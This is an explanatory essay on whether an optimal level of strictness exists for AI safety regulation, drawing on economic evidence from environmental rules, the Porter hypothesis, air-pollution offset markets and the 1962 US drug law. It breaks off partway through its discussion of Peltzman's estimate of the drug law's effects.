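# Is there evidence for an optimal stringency of AI safety regulation?

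## What an optimal level of strictness would mean and how it could be tested

The stringency of a safety regulation is how much it demands of those it binds, such as how much evidence a drug company must gather before it may sell a pill, or how cleanly a power station must burn its coal. Many economists and policymakers hold that moderate stringency is best, because weak rules leave products unsafe and harsh rules stop firms from inventing better ones. On a graph with stringency along the bottom, this claim is an inverted U, a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. Economists have looked for such a peak, or calculated where it ought to be, in environmental rules, drug approval, product liability, medical devices, nuclear power and bank capital. They began to study artificial intelligence (AI) in this way only recently, and the harms that people fear most from it have not happened yet.

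Versions of the claim now appear regularly in writing about AI. The finance professor Raghuram Rajan argued in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that the United States tends to regulate too late and too lightly, and Europe too early and too heavily. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) uses liability, the legal duty to pay for harm a product causes, to argue for the claim. It reasons that a firm under very strong liability invents too little, because it bears much of the cost of a bad invention but captures only part of the benefit of a good one. With no liability, firms race to market regardless of the danger.

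Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, explained how the curve could arise. A very loose rule adds paperwork without giving firms a reason to change anything. Tightening it makes a redesign worthwhile. Past some point, compliance costs exceed what the redesign earns, or firms give up and leave the market. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that there is a trade-off to balance, arguing that well-designed rules can deliver safety and innovation together and that little evidence supports sacrificing one for the other.

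### Three different peaks

"Moderate regulation is best" can mean that innovation, safety or welfare (total benefits minus total costs, including harm) peaks at moderate stringency. Meyers and de Streel mean innovation and productivity. The economist Sergio Rebelo and his collaborators mean welfare. Their model, described in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, has an "optimal solution" that balances AI's risks to society against its rewards. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

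An invented example illustrates the gap. Let stringency, s, run from 0 (no rule) to 4 (the strictest rule available). Let the value of innovation be 10 + 4s − s² and the cost of harm be 12 − 3s, both in the same units of money.

| s | Innovation | Harm | Innovation minus harm | Innovation minus ten times harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | −2 | −110 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 4 | −77 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 | −46 |
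| 3 | 13 | 3 | 10 | −17 |
| 3.5 | 11.75 | 1.5 | 10.25 | −3.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Innovation peaks at a strictness of s = 2, while safety is greatest at s = 4, where harm falls to zero. Welfare, defined here as innovation minus harm, peaks at s = 3.5, well past the point where stricter rules begin to reduce innovation. A legislator who set the rule at 2 based on a perfect study of innovation would therefore set it too low to maximize welfare.

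The last column counts each unit of harm ten times, and the best rule becomes the strictest one on the scale. More generally, if harm has weight w, the best s is 2 + 1.5w, so any weight above about 1.33 makes the strictest rule best. The assumptions about innovation are the same in the last two columns, so the whole shift comes from how bad one takes the harm to be. This is why the dispute over AI depends so heavily on the possibility of catastrophic losses.

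The example assumes that each increase in strictness makes people safer, which may not be true of real rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and specialist firms that adapt it. A weak safety standard placed on the specialists alone can lower safety, while suitable standards on both parties raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), rules increase firms' investment in safety until they become so strict that the provider may quit the market. Both results depend on assumptions about how firms bargain and invest. They show that safety could fail to rise steadily with strictness, but not whether this happens under real rules.

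### Measuring stringency

Stringency has no natural unit, so researchers use stand-ins. The obvious one is compliance spending, which is what firms pay for filters, tests, paperwork and the staff to handle them. But spending also depends on a state's mix of industries, so a state full of refineries will spend heavily even under lax environmental rules. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, corrected for this in US data from 1977 to 1994 and found that industry mix played a large role in the differences between states. Firms also often report these costs themselves, and a firm that wants a rule repealed has a reason to overstate them. Finally, spending misses the harshest effect a rule can have, which is to stop a factory from being built at all.

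Better accounting would not remove all these difficulties. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, named four conceptual obstacles: rules have many dimensions, strictness and its supposed effects influence each other, industries differ, and rules often treat old and new plants differently.

An index measures strictness by scoring policies rather than by adding up spending. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built one for environmental policy and described it in *How stringent are environmental policies?* (2016). Its staff score each policy instrument, such as a tax on emissions or a limit for coal-fired power stations, from 0 to 6, and then combine the scores with equal weights at each stage. Two features of this method matter when looking for an optimal level of strictness. First, the thresholds are based on existing policies,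 so a 6 means strict by the standards of those policies, and the scale doesn't cover rules that nobody has tried. Second, subsidies for clean energy raise the score because they make pollution relatively more expensive, although they don't require anyone to do anything. The index leaves out water, waste and voluntary agreements. It has a correlation of about 0.5 with executives' opinions of how strict policy is, and about 0.5 with energy prices. The OECD interprets this as a sign that each measure captures part of the same thing, which is reasonable, but much of each measure evidently reflects something else.

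An index of this kind also describes the law as written. The effect on a firm depends on enforcement, and the natural measure of that is the expected penalty, which is the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A €10 million fine that one offender in a hundred pays is about equivalent to a €100,000 fine that every offender pays. Researchers can look up the fine, but the probability is much harder to find, and the expected penalty still omits the damage to a firm's reputation.

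For products that need a regulator's permission, review time is another possible measure of strictness, and agencies record it to the day. But a review can be long because the regulator is demanding or because the product is unfamiliar. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites research on American medical devices in which the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it, and the delays fell when regulators issued objective guidance.

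### Measuring innovation

Innovation, the other axis of the graph, is no easier to measure. Spending on research and development is an input, so a firm can spend a great deal and discover nothing, and after a new law some of what is reported as research may be compliance work. Surveys that ask firms whether they have launched new products measure innovation more directly, but response rates are often low and firms over- or under-report.

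That leaves patents, which offices record systematically and researchers can compare across countries over decades. The results can depend on which patents are counted. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares filings in privacy technology before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Across all applications at the European Patent Office, filings from the EU grew by 23 per cent and those from the United States by 47 per cent, which would suggest that the regulation did harm. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, a common proxy for quality, EU filings grew by 71 per cent and US filings by 44 per cent, which would suggest the opposite. Choosing between these results depends on how well international teamwork indicates a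 valuable invention, and it is a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

Even a perfect count of good patents would not measure social value. A patent is evidence that somebody invented something and claimed the exclusive right to it, but not that anyone used the invention or that users were better off. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that early inventors make possible later breakthroughs whose profits they never see, so some patents are worth far more to society than to their owners. Other patents do society more harm than good, yet a rule that prevents a dangerous invention lowers the patent count exactly as much as a rule that prevents a useful one. The subtraction in the numerical example works only because innovation and harm are both in money. Subtracting injuries from patents would require putting a price on each first.

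### Why most studies cannot find a peak

Even with sound measures, most studies could not locate an optimum, because they compare only two regimes, either before and after a law or countries with and without it. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025), for instance, uses the announcement of the GDPR to compare AI innovation in countries that the law affects and countries that it does not. A comparison of two levels of strictness can show which has more innovation, but not where innovation peaks. In the invented example, innovation is 13 at s = 1, 14 at s = 2 and 13 at s = 3. A researcher who compared only s = 1 and s = 3 would miss the peak at s = 2 and might conclude that strictness makes no difference to innovation.

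Comparisons between industries can also mislead because regulators tighten rules where harm is greatest. Suppose harm is 20 − 3s in a dangerous industry and 12 − 3s in a milder one, where s is strictness. A sensible regulator sets s at 3 for the dangerous industry and at 1 for the milder one. Harm is then 11 in the first and 9 in the second, so the strictly regulated industry has the worse record, even though each unit of strictness reduces harm by three units in both. A simple comparison would wrongly suggest that strictness increases harm. Comparisons can also overstate a rule's benefits, since strict rules may drive the dirtiest firms abroad and leave only cleaner ones to be measured.

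Researchers with data on many levels of stringency usually fit a parabola. They regress the outcome y on stringency x and its square, y = α + βx + γx², and conclude that the relationship is an inverted U if γ is negative and statistically significant. *With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2010) showed that this test is too weak. A negative γ shows only that the slope decreases as stringency rises. This can also happen when the outcome rises steeply and then levels off without ever falling, but the fitted parabola will still turn downward at some point, because every parabola with a negative γ does.

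Their test uses the slope of the curve, β + 2γx, at the two ends of the data. For an inverted U, the slope must be positive at the lowest stringency in the data and negative at the highest, and the researcher must be able to reject the contrary at both ends. An equivalent check is to calculate a confidence interval for the location of the peak (a 90 per cent interval, for a test at the 5 per cent level) and see whether all of it lies inside the range of the data.

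The Kuznets curve, another famous hump, illustrates the difference. It holds that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The working-paper version of Lind and Mehlum (2007) tested this on 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term had a t-value of 2.89, which is comfortably significant, but the downward slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, which just passes. The evidence still supported a hump, but less strongly than the standard method suggested. The interval for the peak was also wide, running from 7.44 to 9.58 on a logarithmic scale, which is more than an eightfold range of income per head. If the strictness at which innovation peaks were estimated this imprecisely, a regulator would not know whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

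Lind and Mehlum found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regressions to identify a U or an inverted U, and none had run the full test. They still thought most such work was fairly reliable. Estimated peaks are less reliable when they are close to the edge of the data, which is common in regulation because few governments have tried the extremes.

### Isolating the effect of a rule

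The test of the two end slopes can show the shape of a curve but not what caused it. The main method for estimating causal effects is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. Suppose firms in one country file 100 patents a year before a new law and 110 after it, while filings in a similar country without the law rise from 100 to 130 over the same years. The first country gained 10 where it might have gained 30, so the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 20 patents a year. This estimate relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that filings in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers usually support this assumption by showing that the two moved together in earlier years.

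Difference-in-differences works well for testing whether a rule had an effect. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that using it to work out how strict a rule should be requires a stronger assumption. Comparing tightly regulated firms with unregulated ones gives the effect of tight regulation on the tightly regulated firms. Measuring the effect of the extra strictness requires comparing them with loosely regulated firms, which is valid only if the tightly regulated firms would have responded to the loose rule as the loosely regulated firms did. Trends from before the rule cannot test this assumption, because no firm was under either version then.

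The standard regression also helps little with a curve that changes direction. Callaway and colleagues found that it typically gives most weight to doses near the average and least to the extremes, which is where a rise would turn into a fall. They use the minimum wage as an example. Where employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum below the competitive wage can raise employment and one above it can lower employment, and a single average describes neither effect. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, separated the effect of being treated at all from the response to a larger dose. In data on hydraulic fracturing, the usual coefficient mainly reflected the effect of being treated at all. A published "effect per unit of stringency" may therefore be largely the effect of having a rule.

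### What to look for in each field

How much we can learn about optimal stringency from a regulated field depends on whether stringency varied widely, whether anyone measured the harm, and whether researchers isolated the rule's effect on it.

The data need to cover a wide range of strictness, because a peak can show up only if they extend past it on both sides. If every country in a sample regulates about equally strictly, even the best study can describe only a short stretch of the curve relating strictness to outcomes.

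Without measuring harm, a study can at most find the level of strictness at which innovation peaks, which in the invented example was not the optimal level. Environmental economists can measure emissions with reasonable precision, but Meyers and de Streel note that digital laws pursue privacy, security, competition and fundamental rights at once, and that no single number covers them. Measurement of AI harms has barely begun. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) were still calling in November 2026 for a standardized, independently verified system to track them.

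The effect of regulation is hard to isolate because governments seldom change one thing at a time. The EU paired its climate programme, the Green Deal, with a €1 trillion investment plan, and its AI Act with large subsidies for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević treat the growth in European green and AI patents as the result of rules and money together. The GDPR came without comparable funding, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of the other two.

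## Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

Environmental regulation comes closer than most fields to meeting these conditions. Governments have set air and water rules of very different stringency over the past half-century, and economists can put a money value on some of the damage from pollution. Since 1991 they have also been able to test the specific and controversial claim that strict environmental rules can make firms more inventive and even more profitable.

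### Porter's argument and the objection to it

Michael Porter, a strategy professor at Harvard Business School, made this claim in *Scientific American* in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of waste. A factory that lets solvent escape through its chimney has paid for that solvent, so a redesign that retains it may save money as well as reduce pollution. Well-designed rules would push firms to look for such redesigns, and the resulting innovation "may partially or more than fully offset the costs of complying".

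*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen et al., 2011) describes the mechanisms Porter and van der Linde proposed. A new rule alerts managers to resources they are wasting, and having to collect emissions data makes them more aware of the problem. The rule also makes investing in clean technology less risky, because the firm knows it will need the technology. Since competitors must follow the rule too, no firm can gain an advantage during the transition by delaying the expense.

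Porter and van der Linde argued that these benefits depend on regulators setting the goal and leaving the method to industry, encouraging continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and leaving firms as little uncertainty as possible. Their claim therefore concerns rules that are both strict and flexible. It does not cover a rule that orders every plant to install the same filter, however strict that rule is.

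Porter's early evidence consisted of individual cases. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy the ozone layer, DuPont developed a less harmful substitute. Later advocates added low-solvent paints, which manufacturers developed under American air rules, and new Swedish methods of making paper. These cases show that a rule can prompt a useful invention, but they are weak evidence about the typical firm, because anyone who looks for successes will find some.

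Most economists were sceptical for a simpler reason, which is that a profit-maximizing firm should already have adopted any redesign that saves money. A rule only removes options, and that cannot raise the highest profit the firm can reach. It is also not obvious why a regulator would spot savings that the firm's own managers had missed. Porter answered that firms do not always choose well, and called the belief that they do "Panglossian".

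Theorists have since proposed several ways in which Porter could be right. In some accounts, managers may be averse to risk, stuck in routines, or inclined to put off projects that cost money now and pay off later, and a legal deadline ends the delay. In others, a division head who knows the true cost of a cleaner process can exaggerate it to head office and keep the difference as a larger budget, and regulation can limit the exaggeration.

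A third group of models still assumes that firms maximize profit but adds a market failure, such as rivals copying each other's inventions. In a hypothetical case, two firms can each develop a cleaner process for 10. Each process is worth 8 to the firm that develops it and 8 to the rival that copies it. Neither firm will invest alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 8. If a rule makes both invest, each spends 10 and gains 16, leaving it 6 better off than without the rule.

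All these models assume some failure in the market or inside the firm besides the pollution. They show that a rule can be profitable, but data are needed to determine how common such rules are.

### Weak, narrow and strong versions

The hypothesis was hard to test at first because people meant different things by it. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) separated three claims that researchers still distinguish.

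- The weak version holds that environmental regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. It is compatible with the economists' objection, because the firm may be spending money on pollution research that it could have spent more profitably elsewhere.
- The narrow version holds that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that fix the outcome and leave the process to the firm. Later authors usually test it by comparing flexible instruments, such as pollution taxes, with rules that prescribe a technology.
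- The strong version holds that the shock of regulation leads firms to find new products or processes that comply with the rule and also increase profits. If this were generally true, a rule could be worth having even if nobody cared about the pollution.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis concerns the slope of the innovation curve, and the strong version concerns the slope of the profit curve. These slopes matter for optimal stringency because a positive slope means that a stricter rule would bring more of the outcome, at least for a while. None of the three versions addresses whether either curve has a peak.

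### Effects on innovation

Jaffe and Palmer tested whether American manufacturing industries did more research after their compliance costs rose. They took annual spending on pollution control from a census survey covering 1973 to 1991 and related it to later spending on research and development (R&D), controlling for industry size and government research funding. Industries with high compliance costs did less R&D than other industries, because polluting industries such as metals and timber tend to be low-tech whatever the rules are. Within each industry over time, however, a 10 per cent rise in compliance costs was followed by about 1.5 per cent more R&D. The comparison over time is more credible, and it supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis.

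The effect was small, however, and Jaffe and Palmer rejected the hypothesis that it was the same in all 24 industry groups. A third of the groups had clearly positive effects under both of the time lags they tried, while fabricated metal products had clearly negative ones. They detected no effect on the number of successful patent applications. Firms may have spent more on research without inventing more, or may have improved their processes without patenting the improvements. The patent data may also have been too crude, since the patent office assigned patents to industries by technology and not by the firm that made the invention.

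The evidence on environmental patents is clearer. Ambec and colleagues cite several studies that found more of these patents after regulation tightened, including a large rise in relevant patents in the United States, Germany and Japan after each country introduced strict limits on sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. But green patents can increase simply because inventors have switched from other work.

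Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, addressed both this problem and the problem of finding a fair comparison group. They studied the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. Regulators cap total carbon emissions from power stations and factories and issue permits that firms can trade. To save administrative costs, the system covers only large installations, such as glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two firms can therefore be alike in sales, industry, country and patenting history, while only one owns a plant just above the size threshold.

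Calel and Dechezleprêtre found such unregulated counterparts for 3,428 regulated firms and compared how low-carbon patenting changed in the two groups after 2005. The regulated firms filed 36.2 per cent more low-carbon patents than they would have without the system. Spread over all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in their data, the increase was 9.1 per cent. Because those firms file only a small share of all low-carbon patents, the system raised the European total by less than 1 per cent and accounted for about 2 per cent of the rise in such patents after 2005. Regulated firms did not cut back on other inventions, and patented slightly more of them.

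The matching changed the estimate considerably. Regulated firms' low-carbon patents grew by 125 per cent between the five years before 2005 and the five years after, against 65 per cent for all other firms. If the system had caused the whole gap, it would have raised the European total by 2.6 per cent, more than two and a half times the most that the matched comparison supports.

This is good evidence for the weak version, but at low stringency. The carbon price averaged about €10 a tonne from 2005 to 2009 and was close to zero for much of that time. The gap in patenting between regulated and unregulated firms opened only around 2008, when the second phase began, which people expected to be tighter. That timing suggests stringency mattered, but a single change of phase in the year of a financial crisis cannot establish this.

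*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies' results, covering 58 papers from around the world. On average, regulation had a positive effect on green innovation, though the effect varied by country and level of analysis. The researchers took their results as support for the narrow version too. But they found that command-and-control rules, which tell firms what to do, were the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flexibility is what helps.

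The record of American sulphur rules is similarly mixed. The old rules required power stations to remove 70 or 90 per cent of the sulphur from their smoke, which gave firms no reason to build a scrubber that did better. In 1990 Congress passed a law replacing them with tradable permits, and patents for more efficient scrubbers then increased. But Calel and Dechezleprêtre point to research showing that patenting in sulphur control as a whole fell steeply after the permit market opened in 1995, because many power stations had found it cheaper to buy low-sulphur coal. The permits reduced pollution cheaply partly because firms could comply without inventing anything.

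### Effects on productivity and profits

The evidence for the strong version is weaker. In *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2007) tested the links from regulation to research and from research to profit. They used a 2003 OECD postal survey of managers at about 4,200 manufacturing facilities in the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Hungary and Norway. About a quarter of those approached replied, from 9 per cent in France to 35 per cent in Norway. The managers reported how stringent their environmental rules were, whether the facility had an environmental R&D budget, and how the business had done over three years.

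Facilities under very stringent rules were more likely to have an environmental R&D budget, and facilities with such a budget tended to report better business results. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect gain from stringency of about 0.05 on the scale of the statistical model, compared with a direct loss of 0.14. Innovation therefore offset roughly a third of the direct loss. Porter and van der Linde allowed for partial offsets, but the strong version of the hypothesis is that the gain exceeds the loss.

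A larger study with better data also found a loss. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million annual observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. It measured regulation by plants' treatment under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels every county as meeting or failing the national standard for each major pollutant. In a failing county, a polluting plant that builds or expands must reach the lowest achievable emission rate, whatever the cost, while in other counties regulators take cost into account. The study could therefore follow the same plants through stricter and laxer periods, and compare them with non-polluting plants in the same county and with plants in the same industry elsewhere.

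Greenstone and colleagues measured total factor productivity, the amount a plant produces from given quantities of labour, machinery and materials. Regulation reduces it because if, say, 4 per cent of a factory's workers and machines are busy with compliance, the factory produces about 4 per cent less from the same measured inputs. Among polluting plants that stayed open, productivity fell by about 2.6 per cent in failing counties. This figure understates the loss because plants raise their prices when costs rise, so the value of their output falls less than its quantity, and because the plants that regulation hits hardest close and drop out of the data. After correcting for both, the researchers put the decline at 4.8 per cent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which was 8.8 per cent of manufacturing profits.

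A defender of Porter can reasonably reply that the Clean Air Act of those years was the wrong kind of regulation, because it mostly required plants to install particular equipment. But Jaffe and Palmer noted that almost all American environmental rules of the time prescribed the process as well as the goal. If the strong version of the hypothesis excludes all such rules, it predicts little about the regulation actually in force.

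Other results support the Porter hypothesis. Greenstone and colleagues found that carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise productivity, especially in oil refineries, and Ambec and colleagues cite earlier work showing that refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than others despite tighter air rules. Timing may also matter. Many studies compare productivity with regulation in the same year, which leaves firms no time to innovate. Research that Ambec and colleagues review found that stricter rules in 17 Quebec manufacturing sectors lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the fourth.

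*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of the effect of regulation on productivity or competitiveness. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of facilities, firms or industries.

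Cohen and Tubb consider this pattern consistent with the strong version, and they may be right, because a study of regulated factories leaves out nearby firms that sell them cleaner equipment, while a study of the whole region includes those firms. But the pattern could also arise because rich and productive countries tend to choose strict environmental rules, and it is much harder to separate cause from effect with a few dozen countries than with thousands of factories. The safest conclusion is that environmental rules have usually had modest effects on productivity, and that firms directly under strict rules have more often lost a little productivity than gained any.

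### Looking for a peak

These results concern the direction of the effect, and most of the methods behind them could not have detected an inverted U. In Jaffe and Palmer's equation, each 1 per cent increase in compliance cost changes R&D by the same percentage at every level of cost, so the fitted curve cannot rise and then fall. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared firms inside and outside one system, and Greenstone and colleagues compared two regimes. Averaging studies from lax and strict settings in a meta-analysis might produce a small effect even if regulation strongly helped innovation in the lax settings and strongly harmed it in the strict ones.

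Using compliance cost to measure stringency also makes the strictest rules hard to identify. Jaffe and Palmer pointed out that spending falls when severe rules close many plants, so the harshest regimes would look mild in the data.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a peak. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which a tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuel, and with it the reward for using that fuel more efficiently. For example, suppose a firm burns 100 − 10t tonnes of fuel when the tax is t per tonne, and an invention would cut its taxable emissions by a tenth. The invention saves the firm 0.1 × t × (100 − 10t), which is 16 at a tax of 2, 25 at a tax of 5, and 16 again at a tax of 8, because by then the firm burns little fuel. Research on cleaner fuel burning therefore peaks at a moderate tax. Research on alternatives to fuel could keep rising, so the example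 shows a peak for one kind of invention but not necessarily for innovation as a whole.

The survey that Lanoie and colleagues used allows a rough test because managers chose among three levels of stringency. About 36 per cent called their rules not particularly stringent, 16 per cent called them very stringent, and the rest chose moderate. The table gives the estimated difference from a moderate regime, holding other facility characteristics constant. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. The last row combines the direct effect on business results with the effect through R&D.

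| Outcome | Not particularly stringent | Moderate | Very stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having an environmental R&D budget | −0.26 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Environmental performance | −2.56 | 0 | +1.58 |
| Business results, direct effect | +0.09 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Business results, including the gain through R&D | +0.03 | 0 | −0.08 |

No row has its best result under moderate regulation. Environmental research and environmental performance rise with each step up in stringency. Business results decline, although the difference between lax and moderate rules is too small to distinguish from zero. If managers' answers are accurate, a government that wanted the most environmental research would choose the strictest regime, and one that cared only about profits would choose a lax or moderate one.

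The survey answers may not be accurate, and the wording of the survey makes this worse. It defined a very stringent regime as one with "a great deal of influence on decision-making in the facility". A manager who has set up a research budget because of the rules will naturally choose that answer, so the link between stringency and research is partly built into the question. The index of environmental performance is also flawed. It multiplies how serious a plant's pollution is by how much it has improved, so a dirty plant outscores a clean one when neither has improved. Dirty industries also report stricter rules. When Lanoie and colleagues used a yes-or-no measure of improvement, they could no longer distinguish the effect of very stringent rules from zero.

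Their results contain one apparent inverted U, for technology standards, which prescribe particular equipment. Compared with facilities to which such standards did not apply, environmental performance was higher by 1.86 points where managers called the standards unimportant, 2.39 points where they called them moderately important, and 1.71 points where they called them very important. But the rise and the fall are both smaller than the margin of error on any one of the three figures, so the pattern would fail Lind and Mehlum's requirement of a reliable slope on each side of the peak. For performance standards, which fix a result and leave the method open, the figures rose with each step in importance, from 0.14 to 2.56 to 3.94.

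So the survey offers little support for a peak at moderate stringency, but it cannot rule out a peak at a level stricter than managers in these seven countries had experienced by 2003.

### Testing the optimum directly

Economists can find the best level for a pollution rule without observing what happens when it is too strict, if they know the costs and benefits of tightening it slightly. Pollution control usually gets more expensive as it proceeds, because firms make the cheap cuts first. Welfare is therefore greatest where removing one more tonne costs as much as the harm it prevents. If the next tonne costs less than that harm, the rule is too lenient, and if it costs more, the rule is too strict.

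The economist Wallace Oates accepted in 1997 that the total benefits of American air rules had far exceeded their total costs, but he thought the government had probably pushed some standards well past the optimum. Both can be true, because the early, cheap reductions may account for nearly all the gains. Testing Oates's view requires knowing what it cost to cut the last tonne of pollution, and economists had few estimates of that outside particular industries.

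Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, estimated that cost using markets that arose under the Clean Air Act. In areas that fail the national standards, a large new plant may not add to total emissions. It must pay an existing plant nearby to cut its own emissions permanently, and regulators certify the cut as an "offset". This rule has led to hundreds of local offset markets, each for one pollutant in one area.

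The price in such a market shows what it costs to remove the last ton of pollution. If offsets cost $3,000 per ton of annual emissions, a new plant will clean up every ton it can remove for less than that and buy offsets for the rest. Existing plants will cut emissions and sell offsets as long as doing so costs them less than $3,000 per ton. Both stop where removing one more ton would cost about $3,000. Because firms are spending their own money, the price also includes costs that an engineer's estimate would leave out, such as the disruption of refitting a plant.

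Shapiro and Walker collected offset prices from 16 states and Washington, DC, covering more than 40 markets. Most offsets are permanent, whereas estimates of harm usually concern one year's emissions, so they used the prices of temporary offsets to convert the permanent prices into annual ones. To estimate the benefits, they used a model of how a ton of emissions from each county affects health and other things people value. Most of the damage comes from deaths caused by fine particles. They valued each avoided death at $8.8 million, the EPA's preferred figure, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

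Between 2010 and 2019, removing another ton of nitrogen oxides brought benefits of $42,000 to $50,000, while offsets cost $1,100 to $4,300, depending on how the markets are weighted, so the benefits were 12 to 37 times the cost. For volatile organic compounds, the vapours from fuels and solvents that help to form smog, the ratio was 9 to 29. By this test, American air rules were far too lenient, since benefits exceeded costs in every region and the ratio was above 10 in about three-quarters of the largest markets.

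The exception was Houston, where offsets for volatile organic compounds cost about twice what the reductions were worth. Offset prices there were below $1,000 a ton until 2010 and then rose above $10,000, because cheap gas from hydraulic fracturing brought a rush of new petrochemical plants that needed offsets. The optimal stringency changed with the local economy. It also varies from place to place, since a ton of pollution does more harm where more people breathe it. Shapiro and Walker put the benefit of removing a ton at around $100,000 for nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles and around $1,000 for volatile organic compounds in rural Wyoming. A single national standard of moderate stringency would be too weak for Los Angeles and might be too strict for rural Wyoming.

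The method shows whether rules should be tighter or looser, but not by how much. The cost of cutting another ton rises as rules tighten, and nobody knows how steeply it would rise beyond the range that firms have experienced. Offset prices have grown by 5 to 8 per cent a year in real terms. At that pace, and with benefits unchanged, a market where benefits are now ten times costs would take roughly 30 to 45 years to reach the optimum. Some of the markets have few trades and a wide spread of prices, but when Shapiro and Walker repeated the analysis with median and maximum prices, in the places that report them, nearly all the ratios of benefits to costs remained far above one.

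Their result is consistent with the losses that Greenstone and colleagues measured, though the periods differ. The Clean Air Act reduced the productivity of polluting factories by several per cent, yet decades later, after further tightening, most of its rules were still much too lenient. Productivity can fall with each increase in stringency while welfare continues to rise, because a factory's productivity does not include the benefits of cleaner air to the people who breathe it.

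The conclusion depends on the estimate of harm. Shapiro and Walker calculated that the existing rules would be optimal only if a life were valued at $0.5 million for nitrogen oxides and $1.1 million for volatile organic compounds. Both values are far below the EPA's figure, and also below the $3.7 million from the OECD that they used as a cautious alternative. They could make this calculation only because epidemiologists had followed large populations for years and estimated how death rates change with the concentration of particles in the air. Without that work, they would have had offset prices from about $100 to $10,000 a ton and no way to tell which were too low.

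## The 1962 drug law and the drug lag

A drug regulator can make a mistake by letting a harmful or useless drug onto the market or by keeping a good one off. Doctors can record the injuries that follow the first mistake, but nobody keeps a list of patients who died while a drug that would have saved them was waiting for approval. Economists began to count these deaths after 1962, when the United States suddenly made its drug rules much stricter. The delay or loss of new medicines that followed became known as the drug lag.

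### What the law changed

From 1938, a company had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, the company could start selling. It did not have to show that the drug worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. The main complaint was that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs, exaggerated the drugs' benefits and charged high prices for them. His bill aimed to lower prices, but according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, it had too little support in the Senate to pass.

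Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, saved the bill. It never went on sale in the United States because the FDA had withheld approval under the 1938 law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* describes how news reports about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had helped keep it off the market, raised public support for stronger rules. Congress dropped most of the bill's provisions on prices and passed it as the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962.

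The amendments made three main changes:

- Companies had to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug did what they claimed for it.
- The FDA no longer had a deadline, so its silence no longer counted as approval.
- Companies had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA could change or stop a trial.

The clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, argued that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. Their argument is convincing for proof of efficacy, since a sleeping pill can work and still harm a fetus. It is less convincing for the control of trials, because thalidomide reached American patients through experimental use.

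### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the costs and savings of the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

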